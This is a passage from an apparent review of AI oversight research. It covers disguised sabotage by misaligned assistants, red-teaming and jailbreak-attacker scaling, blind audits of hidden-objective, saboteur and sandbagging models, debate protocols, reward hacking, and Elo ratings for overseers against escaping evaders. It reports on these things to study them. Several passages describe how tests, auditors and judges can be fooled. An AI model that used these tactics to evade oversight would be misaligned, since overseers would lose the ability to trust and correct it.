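The analysis so far assumes that testers recognise every harmful act. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, "pretend", in which a misaligned assistant does whatever benefits it most without risking detection. It might write code with a flaw that looks like an honest mistake or is too subtle for the testers to find. Pretending is worth less to the assistant than open sabotage but more than honest work, so a misaligned assistant never does honest work.

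The general formula shows how strong the incentive to pretend is. If a disguised harm is worth a hundredth of an open one to the assistant, its best strategy is to pretend on every task and never risk open sabotage. It passes all the tests and does 10,000 small harms, which together are worth as much to it as 100 large ones. Disguising the tests better wouldn't help. The developer needs testers who can recognise more kinds of harm, and their ability to do so depends directly on the capability gap between model and overseer.

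These are toy models, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that results that hold in the models may not hold in reality. For example, someone who read only the case in which the assistant can't recognise tests might conclude that enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes. They also discuss two opposite objections to their research programme. Some people think developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use. Others think testing is bound to fail against a superintelligent system, so improving it creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues regard the first view as speculation about future methods and the evidence for the second as far from conclusive. Both judgements seem fair. Which row of the table applies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one kind of task to another.

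### The human substitution test

The human substitution test is a rule of thumb for judging a proposed check more quickly. The evaluator imagines replacing the model with a competent, strategic person who knows that someone may be checking and who might have an agenda, then considers whether the check would still work. A translation exam would, because translators who want the job have no reason to hide their skill. An employer would learn less from a performance review, because employees are on their best behaviour when they expect one. To find out whether cashiers steal, shops put a camera over the till rather than giving them an exam.

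The human substitution test applies to any system that can take possible evaluation into account, may have aims of its own and can adjust its behaviour accordingly. It doesn't assume that models think like people. If a check would fail against a person in the model's place but works on today's models, that is presumably because the models aren't yet capable enough to defeat it. The test can therefore show that a technique has a limit, but not where the limit is or how close current models are to it.

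Critics have objected that people do rely on honesty they have observed. Supervisors stop checking the work of students they have known for years, and parents choose babysitters by reputation. The test's proponents accept that a track record is some evidence of honesty, but reply that no exam tests honesty the way a driving exam tests driving. A newly trained model usually has no representative track record either. The proponents also concede a counterexample to their argument. Hardly anyone tests political candidates for numeracy or certain personality traits, but doing so might well improve matters, so the lack of a test for humans doesn't prove that one would be useless.

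Another critic disputed the claim that moral scruples keep people from testing one another more intrusively. The critic argued that these scruples grew out of strategic considerations, such as the risk that a mistreated partner will retaliate, and that the same considerations would apply to an AI whether or not it deserves moral concern.

The proponents list several ways in which the analogy breaks down. Some make a model easier to evaluate than a person:

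- Developers can examine a model's internal computations, although the methods are still unreliable.
- They can run the same test many times on a model that doesn't remember the last attempt.
- They control much of what the model knows about its situation.
- Law and ethics forbid many tests on people that developers can run on models.

Other factors make it harder to convince a model that a test is real. A model might notice cues that a person would miss, such as odd timing or statistical patterns in its inputs. Copies of a model might coordinate without communicating. A convincing imitation of complex work also takes a lot of effort to build.

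The model's lack of memory between tests is probably developers' largest advantage in practice. The 37% result in the evaluation game depends on it, since an employee facing 1,000 tests would remember them. Developers may give up this advantage, because a model that remembers its past work is more useful to customers.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Red teams search for a model's worst behaviour instead of sampling its typical behaviour as ordinary tests do. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their key advantage over fixed benchmarks is that they can adapt to the system they are testing. The report also warns that red-teaming may miss important classes of risk, and that results can vary with the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools.

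When a red team finds a failure, the developer knows it exists, but finding nothing is harder to interpret. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 random tries miss every failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The team would need about 30,000 tries to bring that down to 5%. At that failure rate, a model that answers a million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

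Random testing assumes that failures turn up by chance, but people who want a model to misbehave look for the inputs most likely to work. A model that was itself planning against its overseer could also choose when to misbehave, and might do so only for a customer with one particular six-digit account number. Ten thousand tests with random account numbers would miss that failure 99% of the time.

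Good red teams choose their attacks deliberately, so 10,000 failed attempts by experts are better evidence that a system resists attack than 10,000 random inputs. How much better depends on how the experts compare with whoever tries next, so red-teaming gives a guarantee only against opponents similar to those already tested.

The usual measure of a red team's results is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of goals in which the attacker gets the model to misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates count as measurements of a system's safety. The counting rule alone can change the rate greatly. If each independent attempt succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker with 25 attempts succeeds at least once 72% of the time, so a team that counts attempts might report 5% while an equally skilled team that counts goals reports 72% for the same model.

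### Red teams and the capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) is the largest test of how red-teaming depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. Language models played the attacker, trying to make other models comply with harmful requests that they should refuse. Models with safety training often decline this role, so the researchers first removed that training from 22 of them. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 29 target models and up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests.

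They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their exam scores. Success against a given target followed an S-shaped curve. It was high when attackers matched or outscored the target, and fell sharply once the target outscored them.

Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap using log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. If the attacker scores *a* on the exam and the target scores *t*, the gap is

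ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)).

In the median trend across targets, the log-odds of success are 1.73 times this gap, minus 0.79. An attacker with the same score as its target would therefore succeed on about 31% of the requests. To forecast how human red teams will fare, the researchers assumed a human attacker would score 89.8%. On the same curve, that person would succeed about 11% of the time against a target that scores 95%, and less than 1% of the time against one that scores 99%.

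These falling figures are to some extent good news, because human criminals' success rates would fall in the same way. But the overseer also learns less from each failed attack. If a red team breaks 1% of a strong model's refusals, the model may be safe, or it may have weaknesses that are beyond the team's ability to exploit.

The curve has weaknesses as a threshold for planning ability. An academic exam has no opponent in it. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the exam's social-science sections than on its science and engineering sections, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that psychological insight and persuasiveness help. But able models score well on nearly everything, so the correlation is weak evidence about which skills make attacks succeed. Four early Llama models from Meta were also much harder to break than their scores predicted. The researchers attribute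 this to unusually heavy safety training, which means that a developer can move a model off the curve without making it more capable.

Later work supports the view that better reasoners make better attackers. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) reports that models which reason before answering could act as attackers with little more than an instruction to do so, and that they sometimes succeeded against models of their own generation. But the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only about a billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models after being trained to attack. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their framework could fail in this way, because an exam score wouldn't reflect such training.

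OpenAI has since shown how much specialised training can improve an already capable attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it. It specialises in planting instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 competition between human red-teamers and replaced the humans' attacks with ones from GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and no practice against the defender. It did better with practice, and GPT-Red did better still, succeeding in far more scenarios than the humans had.

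The defender was GPT-5.1 throughout. A developer who had relied on the human red-teamers' results would have considerably overestimated its safety. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 presumably contain about the same knowledge of biology and law, so an exam such as MMLU-Pro would show little or no gap between them. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than human red-teamers in every respect. People may, for example, think of kinds of attack that it doesn't try.

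When the researchers replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks against earlier models in the GPT-5 series, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against the oldest as against later ones. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and in a rerun of the competition scenarios GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. That is a large improvement against a very strong attacker, but GPT-Red had helped to train the model, and a different attacker might find other weaknesses.

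### Blind audits

Researchers can test whether a misaligned model would be noticed by deliberately training one and having testers investigate it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which involved exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

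This is encouraging evidence that auditors can discover an aim nobody has told them about. But the model wasn't planning against them. Its training had given it a habit of concealment, and it didn't study the auditors' methods or change tactics when they got close. The result is therefore a guarantee only against the kind of opponent tested, one that does little to counter an audit.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI auditors that can. One of them solved the same puzzle in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

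Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to a secret preference for one country's interests. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time, with ten guesses allowed. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained to acquire the behaviour and hide it. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. Those models all came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and did not obviously differ in their ability to plan.

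Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a blind test of Anthropic's release audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's summaries and scores alone would have exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts.

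The researchers hadn't trained these saboteurs to hide, which they call the main limitation of the work. One saboteur did reason like the misaligned assistant in the evaluation game. When someone pressed it to release another model without authorisation, it considered that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and then it refused. The auditor could see this reasoning because the model wrote it down. The refusal alone would have counted in the model's favour.

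Auditors did much worse when people planned against them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in ability tests. The red team could also give the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

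In an earlier trial game, the red team had made only a token effort. Simple methods mostly worked, and the auditors missed one underperforming model. The games differed in other ways too, and Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. Still, the contrast suggests that results against a half-hearted red team can be a poor guide to results against a serious one. Even in the harder game, people did the planning in advance and the models carried it out. None of these exercises included a model that could watch the audit and adapt to it, which would be a different kind of opponent.

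## Debate between models before a weaker judge

In a debate, a second model of similar ability looks for the first model's fault, and the overseer judges the argument between them. In the blind audits, the auditors had to find the fault themselves. Someone who couldn't see through a tax scheme alone might still reach the right verdict after hearing two tax lawyers argue about it. If debate works, the overseer can be a far worse planner than the model, as long as the opposing model plans about as well as the first.

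### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater only for winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, the developer can use a model's answers without a debate about each one.

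"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can check each statement. Alice can't now switch to Hawaii, because a debater who abandons an answer loses. The debate therefore follows one of many possible lines of argument, and a debater with a bad answer should eventually meet an objection they can't answer.

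Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### The 2018 theorem

They also proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. It can answer more if a model supplies evidence that is easy to check, such as a completed sudoku, and still more if a second model can reply to the first.

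If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, and both debaters play optimally, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions about perfect play in Go with a turn limit.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large for it to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 173, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After ten halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a trillion numbers would take only about forty halvings.

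The judge in this example needs no strategy, and Alice loses however cleverly she plays, so this is an any-opponent guarantee. But Bob must know at every stage which figure is false, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem allows for this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, received only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing them. In that test the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that requirement, accuracy fell to 74.4%, so holding debaters to their first answers evidently helps the judge.

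### Matched and opposed debaters

If Bob is much weaker than Alice, he may fail to see which of her figures is false, and the judge can't help him. The theorem allows the judge to be much weaker than the debaters, but it doesn't allow for a wide gap between the debaters themselves. The simplest way to match them is to use two copies of the same model. Even then, one copy may have the harder job, since finding a mistake in a long program can take more skill than making one.

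Copies of a model may also share goals. Zero-sum scoring makes them opponents within the game, and Irving and colleagues argue that they remain opponents even if they remember past debates, because helping the opponent now is always a loss for the debater. This argument applies to debaters that care only about winning. A model with a goal outside the game might leave its copy's lie unchallenged if the lie serves that goal, and accept losing the debate, much as the misaligned assistant in the evaluation game gives up some harmful acts to get released.

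Training discourages such a pact, since a debater that keeps quiet about a flaw gives up a reward. A developer could also train a new critic to look for objections that the first one missed. But finding such an objection would show only that the first critic had missed it, and the developer would still have to find out whether the omission was deliberate.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

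Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument. At least one step must be wrong, but neither she nor Bob, the opposing debater, can tell which. If only one step is wrong and Bob has to name it, a random guess has a 1% chance of being right. Alice can win without knowing where the flaw is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020, without anyone having planned it.

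One reply is to protect honest debaters that have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer always earns more on average, even if it is limited to polynomial time. An honest debater can then beat a far more powerful liar, which relaxes the requirement that the two be evenly matched.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which makes it long. A model that wrote a large program, for example, would need to document how and why every part of it works. Much of the appeal of debate was that nobody had to read the whole argument.

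Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own protocol keeps the debate short by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, Bob wins. This reverses the burden in the 100-step argument, because Bob can give low probabilities to many steps, and Alice can't show which of those probabilities are too low.

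Some sound arguments also lose under this rule. If a conclusion needs all of 100 independent steps to be true, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability to about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be "stable", meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. An argument based on many overlapping tests of a program is more likely to meet this condition than a long chain of deductions.

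Under the guarantee, an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator. An honest estimator also wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, without needing much more compute than the prover. The overseer may therefore miss a true answer if the argument for it is unstable, but shouldn't accept a false one. In July 2026, a revised version of the proof corrected an error in its definition of stability.

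In practice, training may not produce the strategies the proof describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

### Errors that a debater can exploit

All these proofs need a judge who gets the last, simplest claim right. People often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worried that no reply from Bob would change the mind of a judge who already believed a falsehood. They inferred from their theorem that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate, but they didn't know whether people are above that level.

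A judge's average accuracy can overstate how reliable the judge is in a debate, because the debaters decide where the argument goes. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of simple claims. If the claim that ended the debate were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong 5% of the time. But a debater that knows the judge's misconceptions can steer the argument towards them. Adversarial planning therefore still matters in debate, even though the method seemed to let the overseer do without it.

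*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win. Their suggested remedy is a jury. If judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of seven is right about 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if all 101 share a misconception, they will all be wrong together, which could easily happen with a jury of copies of one model.

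### Judges who haven't read the story

Most early experiments gave the debaters more information than their judges because models weren't yet cleverer than them. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations from it. The judge hasn't read the story and must choose between two answers to a question about it. For comparison, in a setup called consultancy, other judges hear from a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

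In 2022 experiments, debates of one or two turns didn't help judges. In 2023, debate between people who had read a story did better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that when language models debated, model judges were 76% accurate and human judges 88%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that training models to debate could also help judges, which earlier training had failed to do.

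The gains shrank or vanished in experiments where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the debaters fetching quotations for a judge who couldn't look them up. An overseer of advanced AI will often have a different handicap, which is being unable to understand the relevant material despite having access to it.

### People and models as judges

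Carro and colleagues used debaters that were more capable than their judges but had no private text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. The researchers divided 507 human participants among five experiments, including one on consultancy. In each experiment, about half of them began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

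| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

With a single adviser, people's accuracy went from 51% to 49%, which isn't a significant change. Debate did help, but people still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That isn't accurate enough to trust a single human judge with a dangerous decision. Judges were more often correct when they were confident. In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence, though only about a quarter of answers were given with that much confidence.

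Most of the model judges ended up more accurate than the human judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy had fallen. Their training data probably included many of the facts, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters, and Gemma too far below them. The human judges don't fit this pattern well, since the gap was presumably widest for them, and the researchers call the explanation tentative.

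Human judges did better as juries. With several people's answers combined and confident answers given more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate as a group brought no further improvement. For model judges, increasing the panel from three to seven made no significant difference. In three-judge panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone was right switched to the majority's wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help seven-judge panels drawn from a mix of five models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

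These results fit the worry about shared misconceptions, but the mixed panels' prompts also included varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. The debaters also argued for assigned statements rather than looking for the claims a jury was most likely to misjudge. The experiment therefore measures juries' average performance, while an overseer facing an adversarial planner would need to know their worst-case performance.

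### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific condition for success. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

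Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a bad answer.

The successful pairings differed from the failed ones in that the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In one failed pairing, the critic's presence seems to have made the judge work through solutions less often. Reviewers looked at cases that this judge had got right and found that it had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in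 only 16 to 31% when there was one.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a law. They have since added a mathematics setting, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helps when the weak judge is above a certain level of capability. This threshold is a minimum for the overseer, whereas a warning line for the model would be a maximum. A developer can look for the threshold before relying on debate by testing whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Comparing minimums and gaps across tasks would require a common scale, which researchers have tried to supply in a study of four oversight games, including debate.

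The critic's opening statement accounted for all the gain, and later rounds of rebuttal changed almost no verdicts. This is useful in practice because a single critique takes less compute than a full debate. But the range of questions covered by the 2018 theorem depends on long exchanges in which each side answers the other, so this result is only weak evidence that such exchanges would succeed on harder questions.

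### Cooperation instead of debate

Some researchers doubt that the advisers should be rivals at all. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions from expert-level exams on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer. In the cooperative condition, the models looked together for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

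Judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation, 49.2% after debate, and 57.0% when two advisers wrote without seeing each other's arguments. In this setting, judges were therefore less accurate after debate than when the advisers had no exchange.

In a comparison using one pair of advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between the advisers, while weaker judges find an agreed answer easier to use.

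The judge has very little to do in the cooperative method. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. Always backing the better adviser would have averaged 64.6%, slightly more than cooperation did, although a real judge might not know which adviser was better.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they consider debate and cooperation similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But cooperation looks more vulnerable, because two models that agree on a falsehood give the judge no objection to consider. Its benefits depend on neither adviser working against the judge, so it is a poor way to catch a model that is planning against its overseer, though it is promising for getting better answers from honest advisers.

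### Training by debate

This year's experiments with fixed debaters don't show what happens when models practise against a judge thousands of times, as the original proposal intended. Practice gives a model many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. A model that earns higher scores by exploiting those weaknesses, instead of by doing the task better, is reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers withheld the correct answers from the models and used them to measure what was going wrong. When the model trained alone with the judge, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. In the debate version, the same model played both solver and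 critic, and the two roles split the reward according to the judge's votes. If six of eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

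Debate also gave the critic a new way to cheat, by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. In early trials with no limit on the length of criticisms, the critic soon won almost every debate this way. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit its judge with current models unless the developer restricts it. They also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode that instruction. Those critics became true opponents, as the theory requires, but they attacked right answers as well as wrong ones.

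The judge seems to have been the bottleneck. In a separate test, the critic learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

Deliberately weakening the judge led to faster reward hacking. Letting the solver reply to the critic offset much of this, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. But the critic relied mainly on false objections, and the solver responded with pressure tactics. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by another group in which solutions also became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

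Debate can thus improve a model's answers even while the judge's verdicts get worse. A developer who uses debate only for training might accept that, because nobody sees the verdicts once the model is in use. An overseer who relies on the verdict to decide whether a deployed model's action is safe can't accept it.

Kenton and colleagues also tested debaters with instructions to mislead. They told the solver to give wrong answers, but it soon learned during training to ignore this instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a harmful aim in earlier training might not drop it so readily, and a judge can assess mathematics more reliably than a dispute about values or strategy. Their judge also came from the same family of models as the debaters, and a person judging a far more capable system might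 make quite different mistakes.

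## Rating overseers and models on one scale

The debate studies describe the gap between debater and judge only roughly, as small or large. Panfilov and colleagues measured the gap between red team and target using scores from an academic exam, which involves no opponent. Chess players have long used ratings based entirely on results against opponents. In 2025, a group at MIT applied this rating system to AI overseers and the models that try to get past them. The ratings can be used to calculate how likely oversight is to succeed across a given capability gap, provided that skill can be measured on a single scale. Often it nearly can, but there has been a dramatic exception in the board game Go.

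### The Elo formula

The Elo system, which dates from 1961, gives every player a number. If player A has rating *a* and player B has rating *b*, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two equal players can each expect ½. A player 400 points behind can expect 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, and the opponent gets the other 91%. A 200-point deficit gives about 24%, and an 800-point deficit gives 1%.

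The 400 and the 10 are conventions from chess. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) describes the underlying model. Each player has a strength, and a player's expected score is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength and odds of ten to one.

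Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a rating has meaning only within the group of players it came from. Elo also assumes that odds multiply. If A is a three-to-one favourite against B, and B is a three-to-one favourite against C, A must be a nine-to-one favourite against C. This assumption makes it possible to predict a game between players who have never met, but the prediction will be wrong wherever odds don't multiply.

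### Separate ratings for overseer and evader

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an evader, a model that tries to do what the overseer is meant to prevent. They used 14 language models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o, and ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025. In each game, they played the models against one another in both roles and recorded how often each overseer beat each evader. They then gave every model two ratings, one as an overseer and one as an evader, chosen to fit the results as closely as possible.

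One rating per model wouldn't be enough, because a game can favour one role. In hide-and-seek in an empty room, for example, the seeker always wins, so every child would get a high rating as a seeker and a low one as a hider, regardless of skill.

Engels and colleagues wanted to know how much general ability helps in each role. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 14 models' ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is imperfect and may partly reflect how well a model suits people's tastes.

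A lead of 100 Arena points needn't bring a lead of 100 points in a particular game. It might bring 200, or none.

### A floor, a slope and a ceiling

Engels and colleagues expected general ability to help only within a certain range. A toddler who doesn't know how the pieces move loses every game of chess, and a slightly brighter toddler loses every game too. At the other extreme, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and extra intelligence can't help either of them. Between these extremes, the researchers assume that skill at the game rises in a straight line. If *g* is a model's general ability, its rating in the game is

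- *F*, if *g* is below *g*₁
- *F* + *s* × (*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *F* + *s* × (*g*₂ − *g*₁), if *g* is above *g*₂.

*F* is the floor and *s* is the slope. With a slope of ½, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 50 points in the game. The last line gives the ceiling.

The ceiling matters most for oversight. If an evader reached its ceiling at a level the overseer could handle, developers could keep building cleverer models without making that check less reliable, and the overseer would have something close to a guarantee against any opponent.

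Engels and colleagues checked the shape of the relationship between general ability and rating in a counting game. Two players count upwards, each adding between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can force a win by saying "1" and then always stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. If the opponent adds three numbers, for example, the first player adds two. The researchers asked models to write programs that play the game, then played the programs against each other. The ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off among models that had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the pattern well.

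The strongest models had higher ratings as first player than as second, as expected when the rules guarantee the first player a win. This illustrates why each role needs its own rating.

Neumann and Gros had earlier seen a similar slope and ceiling in programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. In Connect Four, ratings rose steadily with the size of a program's neural network. Their formula gives a program an expected score of about 65% against an opponent with a network half the size. The trend broke only when programs came within about ten points of a perfect player.

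In both studies, the researchers knew what perfect play looked like and could tell that a flat line was a ceiling. Nobody knows this for a realistic oversight game, so flat ratings there could mean either that the models have reached a ceiling or that they are all still at the floor.

### Four oversight games

For the main study, Engels and colleagues chose four games.

| Game | Overseer | Evader | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Evader's rating as general ability rises |
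|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers | one hidden killer | rises, more steeply | rises |
| Debate | the judge | two opposing debaters | rises | flat |
| Hidden faults in code | a reviewer | a programmer who hides a fault | rises slightly | rises, more steeply |
| AI escape | a monitor | an AI that tries to escape | rises | roughly flat |

In Mafia, the killer secretly eliminates one player each night. Each day the remaining players, including the killer, discuss who the killer might be and vote to remove a suspect. Both roles improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster, so extra ability seems to help more with detecting deception than with deceiving. Part of the reason may be that a better overseer model improves all the villagers at once. Engels and colleagues tested only five villagers against one killer, and they warn that several killers, or players of mixed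 ability, could change the result.

In **debate**, the two debaters argued for three rounds before a judge who couldn't see the source material. Better judges reached the truth more often, but better debaters didn't mislead judges more often. The researchers expected the second result because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. The pattern held on three of four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither side improved much. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might cooperate instead of opposing each other. Debaters might also be better at defending some positions than others, whether or not those positions are true.

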